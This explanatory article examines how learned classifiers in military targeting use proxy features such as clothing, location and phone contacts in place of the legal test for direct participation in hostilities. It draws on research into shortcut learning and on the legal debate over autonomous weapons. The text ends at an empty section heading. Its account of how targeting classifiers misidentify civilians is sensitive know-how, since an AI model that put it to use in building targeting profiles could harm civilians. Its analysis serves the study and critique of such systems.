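# Proxy features in place of protected legal status in learned classifiers

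## How a classifier comes to use clothing, posture or place instead of legal status

A proxy feature is a measurable property that correlates with a category in a dataset but does not make anything a member of that category. For example, many fighters wear military-style clothing, but wearing it does not make someone a fighter. Proxy features matter in war because armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence in choosing targets, as *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes. These programs work from images, phone records and other data, and developers train many of them on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Clothing, posture, location and contacts are comparatively easy to extract from such data, but a person's legal protection from attack depends mostly on what that person is doing.

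### The principle of distinction

Under the principle of distinction in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish between combatants and civilians, and direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Soldiers in a state's regular forces are lawful targets because of their membership, whatever they are doing, until they leave active service or are out of the fight. Civilians' protection depends on their conduct. According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which draws on the two 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

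*Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's interpretation of direct participation, which does not bind states. It defines direct participation as specific acts that meet a three-part test of harm, causation and connection to the conflict. Domestic law does not enrol fighters in a rebel army or militia, so the guidance counts them as members of an armed group only if they hold a *continuous combat function*, a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. They lose civilian protection for as long as they hold that role. Military medics and chaplains are also protected, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. So are fighters who are *hors de combat*,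 meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. All these people have *protected status*, which means that no party may attack them, and an attacker must presume this status in case of doubt.

Melzer accepts that uniforms, distinctive signs or certain weapons may openly show a continuous combat function, and that a record of repeated participation may show one too. Melzer excludes family ties and abstract affiliation because these criteria are prone to error, arbitrariness and abuse. A uniform is therefore only evidence of the function, and a member of an armed group who holds that function has the same legal position with or without one.

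### Learning from labelled examples

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a phone record, to one of a set of categories. To train one, developers collect examples and attach to each a *label*, the name of the category to which they believe it belongs. A *feature* is any measurable property of the input on which the answer can depend, from the colour of a patch of pixels to the number of calls a phone made at night. Training usually starts from arbitrary internal settings. The training program compares the classifier's answers with the labels, computes a penalty for the errors, changes the settings slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it searches for the function $f$ with the smallest average penalty over $n$ examples,

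$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the penalty for answering $f(x_i)$ when the label is $y_i$.

The formula contains inputs and labels, but not what makes a label correct. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds that are labeled without any statement of what defines either kind. A classifier can therefore lower the penalty just as well by using the water behind the bird as by using the bird itself.

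Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave this pattern its name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on the usual test data but fails when a proxy feature no longer predicts the category. In their smallest demonstration, they trained a simple network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but because it had learned position, it did no better than random guessing once the experimenters broke the link between shape and position.

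Ordinary testing would have missed this. Developers commonly split a dataset at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in how the data was collected appears in both. Geirhos and colleagues note that rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all pass such a test on the star and moon pictures.

### A worked example with dress

In a hypothetical training set, half the people are fighters and half are civilians taking no part in hostilities. In this set, 95% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians wear military dress. A rule that uses only dress, labelling everyone in military dress a fighter and everyone else a civilian, correctly classifies 95% of each group and is therefore 95% accurate overall.

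Now an army uses the classifier in a district where 60% of fighters dress as civilians and 20% of civilians wear military-style clothing. The rule finds only 40% of the fighters and also flags 20% of the civilians. The second figure is its *false alarm rate*, the share of people outside a category whom a classifier places in it. With equal numbers of fighters and civilians, its accuracy is (40 + 80) / 2 = 60%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

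The rule is the same in both places. It misclassifies every civilian in military dress and every fighter in civilian clothes, who together make up 5% of the training set but 40% of the evenly divided district. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst; in this example, it is zero in both places.

Equal numbers of fighters and civilians also make the rule look better than it is. Suppose that 200 of the district's 10,000 people are fighters. The rule flags 80 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so 96% of the people flagged are civilians. Overall accuracy still rises to 79%, because most residents are civilians in civilian clothes. A classifier that used only dress and fitted the training data well would give each of the 2,040 people flagged a 95% probability of being a fighter.

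A classifier may rely on other features even when the training pictures show conduct. Suppose 30% of the fighters' pictures, in each kind of dress, show an act of fighting, and no civilian's picture does. With equal numbers of fighters and civilians, three possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule: call a person a fighter if the picture shows | Accuracy in training | Fighters found in the district | Civilians flagged in the district | Accuracy in the district |
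|---|---|---|---|---|
| military dress | 95% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| an act of fighting | 65% | 30% | 0% | 65% |
| either one | 95.75% | 58% | 20% | 69% |

The rule based on conduct alone never flags a civilian, but it misses most fighters, so training that minimises error heavily penalises it. Adding conduct to dress reduces training error by less than one percentage point, so training does little to make the classifier use conduct. Steinmann and colleagues report that models tend to drift towards shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the proxies. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the most common penalty function, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

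Making a model larger does not reliably solve this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 publicly available models that match pictures with text and found almost no relation between a model's size and its worst-group accuracy when two misleading cues were present at once. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) discusses models that answer questions about pictures, and identifies the usual pairing of objects with certain backgrounds as an important reason these models report things that are not there.

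### Where the proxies come from

Some misleading correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds, and fighters generally wear military dress more often than civilians. Steinmann and colleagues separate these from correlations created by how the data are gathered, which can easily make location a proxy. If an army has watched some districts more closely than others, it will have found and attacked more targets there. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) point out in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that even an accurate record of past targets will then be skewed toward those districts.

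Developers also choose proxies deliberately when they cannot directly measure what they want. SIPRI gives the example of raised arms as a proxy for surrender. Developers need proxies most where fighters wear no uniform. Bruun and Bo write that in these cases the *target profile*, the pattern of sensor data that triggers a weapon system to apply force, has to rest on assumptions about hostile behaviour, functions and characteristics. Their examples include a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy where migrant workers rely on them, and one that targets groups of armed men where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate.

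### What is peculiar to legal status

Classifying legal status poses three difficulties that classifying birds and stars does not. First, the sensor may not capture the fact that determines a person's status. A photograph of a landbird in front of a lake still shows the bird, so a better-trained classifier could use it. A photograph of someone standing beside a pickup truck may not show whether that person fights for an armed group, raises money for it or is waiting for a lift. Melzer classes an armed group's financiers, recruiters and propagandists as civilians unless their work also includes direct participation in hostilities, even if they continuously accompany its fighters. If two people of opposite status produce the same data, a classifier gives both the same answer, and more examples of the same kind will not help.

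Legal status can also change within minutes while most proxy features stay the same. A soldier who surrenders gains protection at once. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection for the duration of the act, including the journey there and back, and then regains it. Melzer mentions people who act as farmers by day and fighters by night. If such a person holds no continuous combat function, they are protected while farming at noon but not while taking part in an attack at midnight. Their clothing, address and phone contacts may be identical at both times, and a classifier that depends on these features will then be wrong at one of those times.

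The labels may also rest on proxies, because an analyst who labels people in drone video often has only their dress, location and company to go on. Geirhos and colleagues describe a civilian parallel, an Amazon hiring tool that was trained on past human decisions and came to prefer men. In the dress example, suppose that analysts in the new district label everyone in military dress a fighter and everyone else a civilian. The dress rule then agrees with every label and scores 100% on the test, although it correctly classifies only 60% of a population evenly divided between fighters and civilians. Fresh test data from the district would not expose the error if analysts labelled it the same way.

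### The contrast with proxy discrimination

Anti-discrimination law also has a debate about proxies, and the shared vocabulary can cause confusion. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a lending system whose training data omit skin colour but include postcodes. The system learns that people from one postcode were likely to default. If postcode correlates with skin colour, the lender ends up treating people differently by skin colour. The article quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who attribute the problem to "redundant encodings", meaning that other data already encode membership of the group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adds surnames and occupations as examples of such data, and concludes that leaving out the protected attribute is not enough. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) reserve the term *proxy discrimination*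 for a neutral-looking practice that is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it disproportionately affects a protected group.

A lender must ignore the trait behind the proxy, so a postcode that predicted race perfectly would make the lender's problem worse. An attacker must determine protected status, so a feature that predicted it perfectly at every moment would solve the attacker's problem. Deleting a suspect feature is a natural but insufficient first step for a lender. Deleting dress from a targeting classifier would remove evidence that Melzer allows and leave the classifier to rely on posture or place instead, without adding any fact about conduct.

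The two problems overlap when the proxy is itself a trait such as race, age or sex. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), on American college admissions, distinguishes using proxies for race from using race as a proxy for something a college may lawfully consider, such as courage. A targeting system that treats sex or age as a sign of combatant status resembles the second case, and Blanchard and Bruun call this "proxy discrimination". The law of armed conflict also bans "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination by race, religion, sex and similar traits. That ban covers the treatment of people already in a party's power, but according to Bruun and Bo it is less clear whether it also governs the choice of targets.

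## The legal test for direct participation in hostilities, set against what sensors record

Two rules in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, govern most questions about a civilian's protected status. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Additional Protocol II, which covers conflicts within a state, repeats the rule on participation.

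Neither treaty defines direct participation. Between 2003 and 2008, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the TMC Asser Institute held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, to clarify the term. The experts disagreed on several points, and the guidance Melzer then wrote gives the ICRC's own view. In that view, the presumption in case of doubt applies both to whether a person belongs to an armed group and to whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation.

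### The three criteria

An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of Melzer's criteria: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

An act reaches the *threshold of harm* if it is likely to impair a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people or objects protected from attack. The harm need not occur. Military harm can be of any size and need not involve a weapon. Melzer's examples include clearing the enemy's mines, tapping the phones of its high command and passing on the position of a target. Cutting off a town's electricity does not reach the threshold unless it also hampers one side's forces.

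*Direct causation* means that the act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes it in one step. The second condition covers a drone crew in which one person flies the aircraft, another marks the target and another relays orders, although few of them would cause harm alone. It does not matter whether the act is indispensable. An army cannot fight without food and ammunition, but the workers who produce them participate only indirectly. Melzer treats planting and detonating a roadside bomb as direct participation, and assembling it in a workshop as indirect. The experts disagreed on whether assembly could sometimes count as preparation for a specific attack.

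Nearness to the harm, in space or time, is only an indication that a person caused it directly. Someone who lays a mine that explodes weeks later causes the harm directly, while someone who cooks for troops during a battle does not. A classifier that relies on how close people are to the fighting will therefore tend to flag the cook and miss the person who laid the mine.

*Belligerent nexus* requires that the act be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another. Melzer judges this by the act's objective purpose, not the person's motives, so even civilians forced by a party to take part can lose protection. Refugees who crowd a road may delay an army just as much as civilians who block it to cover a rebel retreat, and the two groups could look the same from the air, but only the second participates in hostilities. Civilians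 who defend themselves with necessary force against soldiers looting their homes do not participate either, even if they shoot.

### When protection ends and returns

The words "for such time" cover preparation for a specific act, the act itself, and the journey there and back. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a specific attack counts, even if the attack is planned for the next day, but moving the same bombs into storage for unspecified later use does not. The return journey ends once the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapon and going back to other activities.

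Lawyers call this on-and-off protection the "revolving door". Melzer defends it, arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Forces in the field also have no reliable way to tell that a civilian has participated persistently and intends to do so again. The same reasoning counts against an army using a classifier's score of a civilian's past movements or contacts as grounds for attack at any time.

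The revolving door does not apply to people with a continuous combat function, whom Melzer no longer classes as civilians. Opposing forces may also attack them between operations. Otherwise these fighters would have an advantage over regular soldiers, whom the enemy may attack at any time. The function can begin before a person's first fight, if the group has recruited, trained and equipped them to take part continuously. Signs that someone has given up the role include a lasting physical distance from the group, a return to civilian life or a permanent move to political work. Someone who trains with a group and then goes home resembles a reservist, and is a civilian until the group calls them back.

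The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual uses a broader standard than harm in one causal step. Its definition of direct participation includes acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. It also rejects "revolving door" protection, in which civilians who participate in a recurring pattern regain protection between acts, on the grounds that these civilians would otherwise be better placed than regular soldiers. Melzer accepts that argument for members of armed groups but not for civilians who act sporadically. Past conduct therefore carries more legal weight under the American approach, but only if it was participation rather than mere contact with fighters.

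### How certain an attacker must be

Armed forces also disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. An ICRC commentary on the protocol would have the attacker seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Critics call this unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the rules that several countries have adopted:

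| Country | Standard |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful |
| France and Spain | The attacker must have reasonable certainty |
| United States | The attacker must honestly believe, in good faith and on more than speculation, that the target is lawful |

The American manual adds that being a man of military age is not by itself enough to justify an attack. Sari argues that the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

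### Four people under observation

The four people in the table are hypothetical, although Melzer discusses acts like theirs. For each person, the table shows what surveillance might record and which proxy features a classifier might use in place of the missing facts.

| Person | Video | Phone record | Likely proxy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man digging beside a road at night | A crouching figure, a tool and disturbed earth | A phone that stays at the roadside for twenty minutes | The hour, the posture and earlier bombings on the road |
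| Lookout during an ambush | Someone on a roof, facing the road | Short calls to a phone near the ambush | A position overlooking the road, and contacts |
| Driver carrying ammunition | A truck and its route, perhaps with crates | A phone moving along the same route | The type of vehicle and its distance from the front |
| Fighter walking home | A man on a path, perhaps with a rifle | A phone that was near an attack and then moves to a house | Recent location, company and address |

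A man seen digging may be burying a bomb meant for a military convoy, hiding rifles for later use or mending a water pipe. Planting the bomb meets all three criteria for direct participation. He keeps his protection if he is hiding rifles, because Melzer lists hiding weapons among general preparations. An attacker therefore needs to know what the man is putting in the ground and why.

Suppose that only the bomb and the pipe are possible, and that digging looks the same in both cases. Bayes' rule shows how much the video then contributes:

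$$\frac{P(B\mid x)}{P(W\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid B)}{P(x\mid W)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(W)},$$

where $x$ is the video, $B$ means that he is planting a bomb and $W$ that he is mending a water pipe. Both acts produce the same video, so the first fraction on the right equals 1. The odds after watching the video are the same as the odds before. Those earlier odds come from how often people plant bombs or mend pipes on such a road at such an hour. A classifier would have to learn them from its training data. If it reported a 90% probability of a bomb, that figure would reflect the history of similar places and times, and not anything that set this man's conduct apart.

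A lookout for an ambush participates directly in hostilities, even if the attackers have other lookouts and could manage without this one. Melzer also reports an example from the expert meetings, in which a woman repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover in order to reveal their position to the enemy. The experts thought that whether she was participating directly depended on how important her information was to the specific attack. An attacker who sees someone making a call from a roof therefore needs to know what the person is saying, and to whom. The caller might be a resident telling a brother who lives near the ambush to stay indoors. Records of phone numbers, call times and locations would not distinguish this resident from a lookout, but a recording of the conversation might.

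A classifier could identify an ammunition truck correctly and still be wrong about its driver. The truck is a military objective wherever it is going, so an army may attack it, subject to the other rules on attacks. A civilian driver who delivers ammunition to a firing position in use at the front is almost certainly participating directly in hostilities. One who drives it from a factory to a port is not, and an attacker must count that driver's likely death as civilian harm when judging whether the attack is proportionate. Whether a driver is participating directly depends on the load's destination and its link to a particular operation. Distance from the front is a reasonable clue to both, but a truck delivering food to the same firing position would be equally close. Melzer adds that drivers who do not know they are transporting a bomb keep their protection.

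Whether opposing forces may attack a man walking home after an attack depends on his role, his past participation, and whether either has ended. If he is a civilian who joined a single attack, he has no protection while he withdraws, but regains it once he has put away his weapon and resumed other activities. If he holds a continuous combat function in an armed group, opposing forces may attack him on the path and later in his house, unless he is hors de combat. If he has left the group for good, he is a civilian again. Under the American approach, a pattern of participation could leave him open to attack even if he belongs to no group. A phone record can show that he was near the attack, but people fleeing it would leave a similar trail.

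In each of the four cases, one additional fact could change the legal answer without changing the recording. A label such as "digging at night" or "ammunition truck" therefore describes something different from a person's protected status. Sensors may still sometimes establish participation if they record more, such as the man connecting a detonator or the truck stopping beside a gun.

### The argument that a target profile cannot contain the test

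The dispute over whether a machine could apply the test is sharpest for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select a target and apply force without further human intervention. Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for the British weapons-policy organisation Article 36, describes how such systems operate. A program compares sensor data with a target profile, and the weapon applies force if they match. A person chooses what kind of thing to strike, but the sensor data determine the place and time, which a person would choose with an ordinary gun or bomb.

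Moyes illustrates this with landmines. A simple anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms. Its designers intend it for enemy soldiers, but civilians, animals and vehicles also match the profile. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kilograms, which excludes most people but does not distinguish a tank from a bus. Every such system has a set of things the user means to attack and a set of things that match the profile. More elaborate sensors can bring the two sets closer together, but the longer a system operates and the more objects it encounters, the more likely something is to match by mistake.

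Moyes considers a profile of "enemy combatants" especially risky because a person's identity as a combatant can change. His practical objection to learned profiles is that a commander who cannot find out which features a classifier uses cannot predict which bystanders will match. The false matches may not look like the intended targets to a human.

In *Targeting people*, another 2019 paper for Article 36, Maya Brehm doubts that a program can adequately encode direct participation, membership of an armed group or being hors de combat, because these categories are fluid and applying them requires value judgements about concrete circumstances. Sensors capture contours, gestures and similar "proxy indicators" that stand for human beings. Detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

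This argument contains two separate claims. The first is that the sensors do not record the relevant facts. The four cases support this, since the contents of the hole, the words on the phone and the destination of the truck are all missing. Better intelligence could sometimes supply them, so this claim depends on what a given system can observe. The second is that the legal concepts require judgement even when the facts are known. This claim applies more strongly to borderline cases, such as how closely a preparation must be tied to a later attack, than to a driver unloading shells beside a gun that is firing.

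One proposed remedy is to add profiles of things that a weapon must not attack, such as a medical emblem. Moyes objects that this would reverse the presumption of protection. Under Article 50(1), people do not have to prove that they are civilians, but a weapon that held fire only when it detected a sign of protection would require them to.

### The ICRC's call for a ban

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, calls for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would also prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits on their targets, duration, area and situations of use.

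The legal argument starts from the position that humans, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon could make, throughout its area of operation and for as long as it remains active. This may be possible for a weapon that attacks missiles over open sea, but it is far harder for one that attacks people, because their status can change quickly between activation and strike. A man who was a lawful target when the user activated the weapon might still match its target profile after he had left the fight.

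The ICRC fears broader uses of autonomous weapons than are common today. It reports that, except for mines, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and under human supervision.

The position paper does not cover decision-support systems, which give recommendations to people and do not apply force themselves. Its proposed ban would not stop an army from using a classifier to produce a list of suspected fighters for officers to approve, even if the classifier relied on the same proxy features.

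### The case for lawful machine selection

Sari rejects the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated. He relies on Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, which requires those who plan or order an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. He divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the particular person or object about to be attacked is the intended target. A human can decide beforehand that a category of object is a lawful target. When a weapon selects its own targets, only the final task identifies the actual object, and it can only happen after the weapon is activated.

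Sari's main objection to the ICRC is that if humans had to complete every legal assessment before activation, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, because at that point there is no specific target to assess. Yet the ICRC would allow some autonomous weapons. Sari therefore asks whether a machine can perform each task to the standard that the law requires of people. He finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves the tasks to humans, and cites other lawyers who read it similarly. William Boothby considers the article neutral on whether a human or some other entity takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli accepts that the human decision-makers may be far away in time and place, provided that they set the parameters for the attack and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

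The duty also requires effort, so a mistake does not by itself breach it. People make errors when verifying targets too, and the law judges them by what was feasible. Sari still holds that humans must be involved, other things being equal, if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine. But where their involvement would slow an attack until it lost nearly all its military value, he would allow a sufficiently capable system to perform all four tasks, as long as the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

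A related defence is that soldiers also infer legal status from appearance and behaviour, because they cannot observe it directly. NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, defines positive identification as recognising a target with reasonable certainty by observing and analysing its characteristics. Participants in Melzer's expert meetings pointed out that troops responding to an attack often lacked intelligence and had to rely on assumptions drawn from individual conduct. On this argument, if a soldier can lawfully make such inferences, the use of indirect evidence cannot by itself make a machine's decision unlawful.

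This is a strong argument against banning all inference from appearance, but it does not show that a classifier's inferences are as good as a soldier's. A soldier may be able to wait, call out, change position or ask a local resident, and can notice something nobody anticipated. The experts also observed that troops relying on such assumptions would generally limit their response to the duration of the hostile acts. Soldiers can also be frightened, prejudiced or wrong, so the comparison has to be between actual soldiers and an actual system in the same conditions.

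Sari's two examples show why people are harder to classify than some objects. One is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto a transmitter that matches its stored library. The signal it detects is the feature that defines the target category. The other is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that compares camera images with learned representations of its targets. Sari notes that these learned features are proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the system's reliability depends on how well the two correspond.

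People emit nothing equivalent to a radar signal. The nearest equivalent might be the flash of a gun firing at troops, which is evidence of an act and not just of identity. But detecting the flash would not distinguish a civilian taking part in hostilities from one defending a home against looters, and it would miss a lookout who does not fire. The strongest examples of lawful machine selection involve targets with a distinctive physical signature, so they do not carry over easily to direct participation.

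Sari also suggests that a machine could apply the presumption in Article 50(1) by withholding an attack whenever its confidence in a match fell below a set level. This would work only if the confidence figure were accurate where the system was used. The dress classifier in the earlier worked example assigned 95% confidence to everyone it flagged, even in a district where almost all of them were civilians, so neither a "more likely than not" test nor a 90% threshold would have ruled out an attack on any of them. Sari would presumably regard this as a defect in the system and not as an objection to delegation, since he makes lawfulness depend on adequate performance. But his defence of delegation then depends on evidence of how a system performs among the people it will observe.

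### Applying the test to stated facts

A language model can apply the three criteria to a written description of a case. Suppose the description reads: "A civilian is driving shells to a gun that is firing at enemy troops." The model only has to connect these facts with Melzer's example of ammunition delivery. A correct answer would show some grasp of the legal test, but not that any system could have established from a video that the driver was a civilian, that the boxes contained shells or that they were going to the gun.

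The distinction matters when developers combine the two kinds of system. An image classifier might label a video "man planting bomb" and pass those words to a language model, which would correctly conclude from them that the man was participating directly. The label would have removed all the uncertainty about the digging before the legal reasoning began. A more faithful description would say that a man dug beside a road for twenty minutes and placed an unidentified object there. Given that description, the language model should apply the presumption and conclude that the facts do not establish participation.

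The legal test can also be difficult to apply when all the facts are known. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* considers a civilian who gives an autonomous hacking system a broad goal, starts it and takes no further part while the system chooses and carries out the attack. The harm does not follow from the civilian's act in one causal step, and no other people carry out the later stages of the operation. By default, Melzer's test would treat the civilian as an indirect participant, like a weapons researcher, even though the attack would not have happened if the civilian had not started the system. Better camera or phone records would not resolve this difficulty.

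### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Sari describes the draft before their group of experts as it stood on 5 June 2026. The draft covers lethal systems that identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, and excludes those for which personnel choose the specific target or group of targets. It would prohibit certain systems and require human judgement and control over the others, though not constant direct control.

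The draft also requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must remain answerable for it. The draft does not specify which parts of target selection a machine may perform, so it does not resolve the central disagreement between Sari and the ICRC.

The campaign for a ban continued after the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, called for states to return urgently to a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

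## Animals and military vehicles: experiments in which the setting decided the answer

An animal's species or a vehicle's type is usually visible in an image, unlike a person's legal status. So if a classifier fails to recognize a clearly visible coyote in a new place, the problem is what the classifier learned.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. It correctly labelled cows in an alpine pasture, but for cows on a beach it either detected no animal or returned only the label "mammal". To measure the problem, they used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Every picture from one trap has nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the scene.

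"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 pictures of 15 classes of animal, taken at 20 places in the American Southwest. The network trained on pictures taken at ten of these places on even-numbered days. It was then tested on pictures taken at the same ten places on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine places that were not in the training data. All the places were in one region, so the animals were much the same. The network misclassified 19% of the pictures from familiar places and 41% of those from new ones.

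The researchers then cropped each picture to a box around the animal and trained the network again. The error rate fell to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap, from about 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the scenery caused much of it. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. A box around an animal includes some ground, and the traps also differed in lighting, angle and type of camera. Each place also had its own mix of species, so features that identified the place could help the network predict the animal.

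Even the type of camera can become a proxy feature. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that subject and equipment are linked in ordinary collections of photographs. For example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers then created stronger links by giving each category its own typical JPEG compression settings, which leave traces that people can hardly see. As they strengthened the link, the trained network became more sensitive to these traces. When the link was strong, the network also became less accurate on ordinary pictures.

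Cropping out the background does not remove such traces, because they are also in the object's pixels. If an army filmed known fighters with one kind of drone and ordinary residents with another, a classifier could learn to recognise which drone took the footage.

### Swapped backgrounds

Places differ in many ways at once, so in *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed the background directly. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined the two in several ways.

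In one version, the researchers removed the object and covered the gap with a repeated strip of the background. Networks trained only on pictures without objects classified about 40–50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Part of this accuracy came from the size of the gap, which hinted at the size of the missing object. A network trained only on objects against black, which had therefore learned nothing about backgrounds, still scored about 23% on pictures without objects.

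Two other versions kept the object and replaced its background, either with one from the same class or with one from a class chosen at random. Both versions involve the same kind of editing, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of an unsuitable background. Networks trained on the nine classes scored 13 to 22 points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones. ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 89.9% to 75.6%. Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points, and the researchers could not explain the smaller drop.

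These figures are averages over random backgrounds. The researchers also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background made it classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

Background can be a useful clue. People use it too, especially when an object is blurred, and the networks needed it to classify about 35% of the original pictures correctly.

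### Why a network may use the weaker clue

An animal's body indicates its species more reliably than the ground it stands on. A network may still rely on the surroundings, even when the animal is clearly visible, because training may not weigh features by reliability alone. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

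To vary the two separately, they built artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. Each example belongs to one of two classes, and a feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign, positive or negative, matches the class. The network does not receive the two numbers themselves but a mixture,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

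where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut easier to extract without making it any more reliable.

The researchers compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data. When both features matched the class 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the stronger signal. When the difference in strength was large enough, they favoured the shortcut even if it predicted the class less well. In one setting, where the shortcut matched the class only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong, networks with more layers relied on it more heavily. Linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias.

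A mathematical analysis of a simplified, very wide network with one hidden layer gives the same pattern. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the feature's signal and $\mu$ is the feature's average distance from zero in standard deviations, which rises with predictivity. Since $\mu$ is 1.28 at 90% predictivity and 1.04 at 85%, the weaker predictor has more influence once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The result gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a real network.

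In photographs, how available a feature is to a network may depend partly on how much of the image it fills. Hermann and colleagues made pictures containing a square and a circle, with the colour of each indicating the class. When the circle was much larger, the network relied on it too heavily, even though the square predicted the class better. They also found that shrinking the background or removing its colour helped a network classify birds shown in the wrong habitat. By the same logic, a jacket and trousers may influence a classifier more than a detonator in someone's hand because they fill far more of the image.

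Availability also depends on the network and how it trains. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted a small white patch in each training picture, at a position that revealed the class. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, relied on the patch least. Vision transformers, which divide an image into pieces and relate them to each other, relied on it most when they were given each piece's position. Faster training settings increased the reliance.

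Outside artificial data, predictivity and availability are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became a better predictor. When images contained several shortcuts, the measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later. A developer who lists the easiest features in advance therefore cannot assume that the rest are harmless.

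### Military vehicles in radar images

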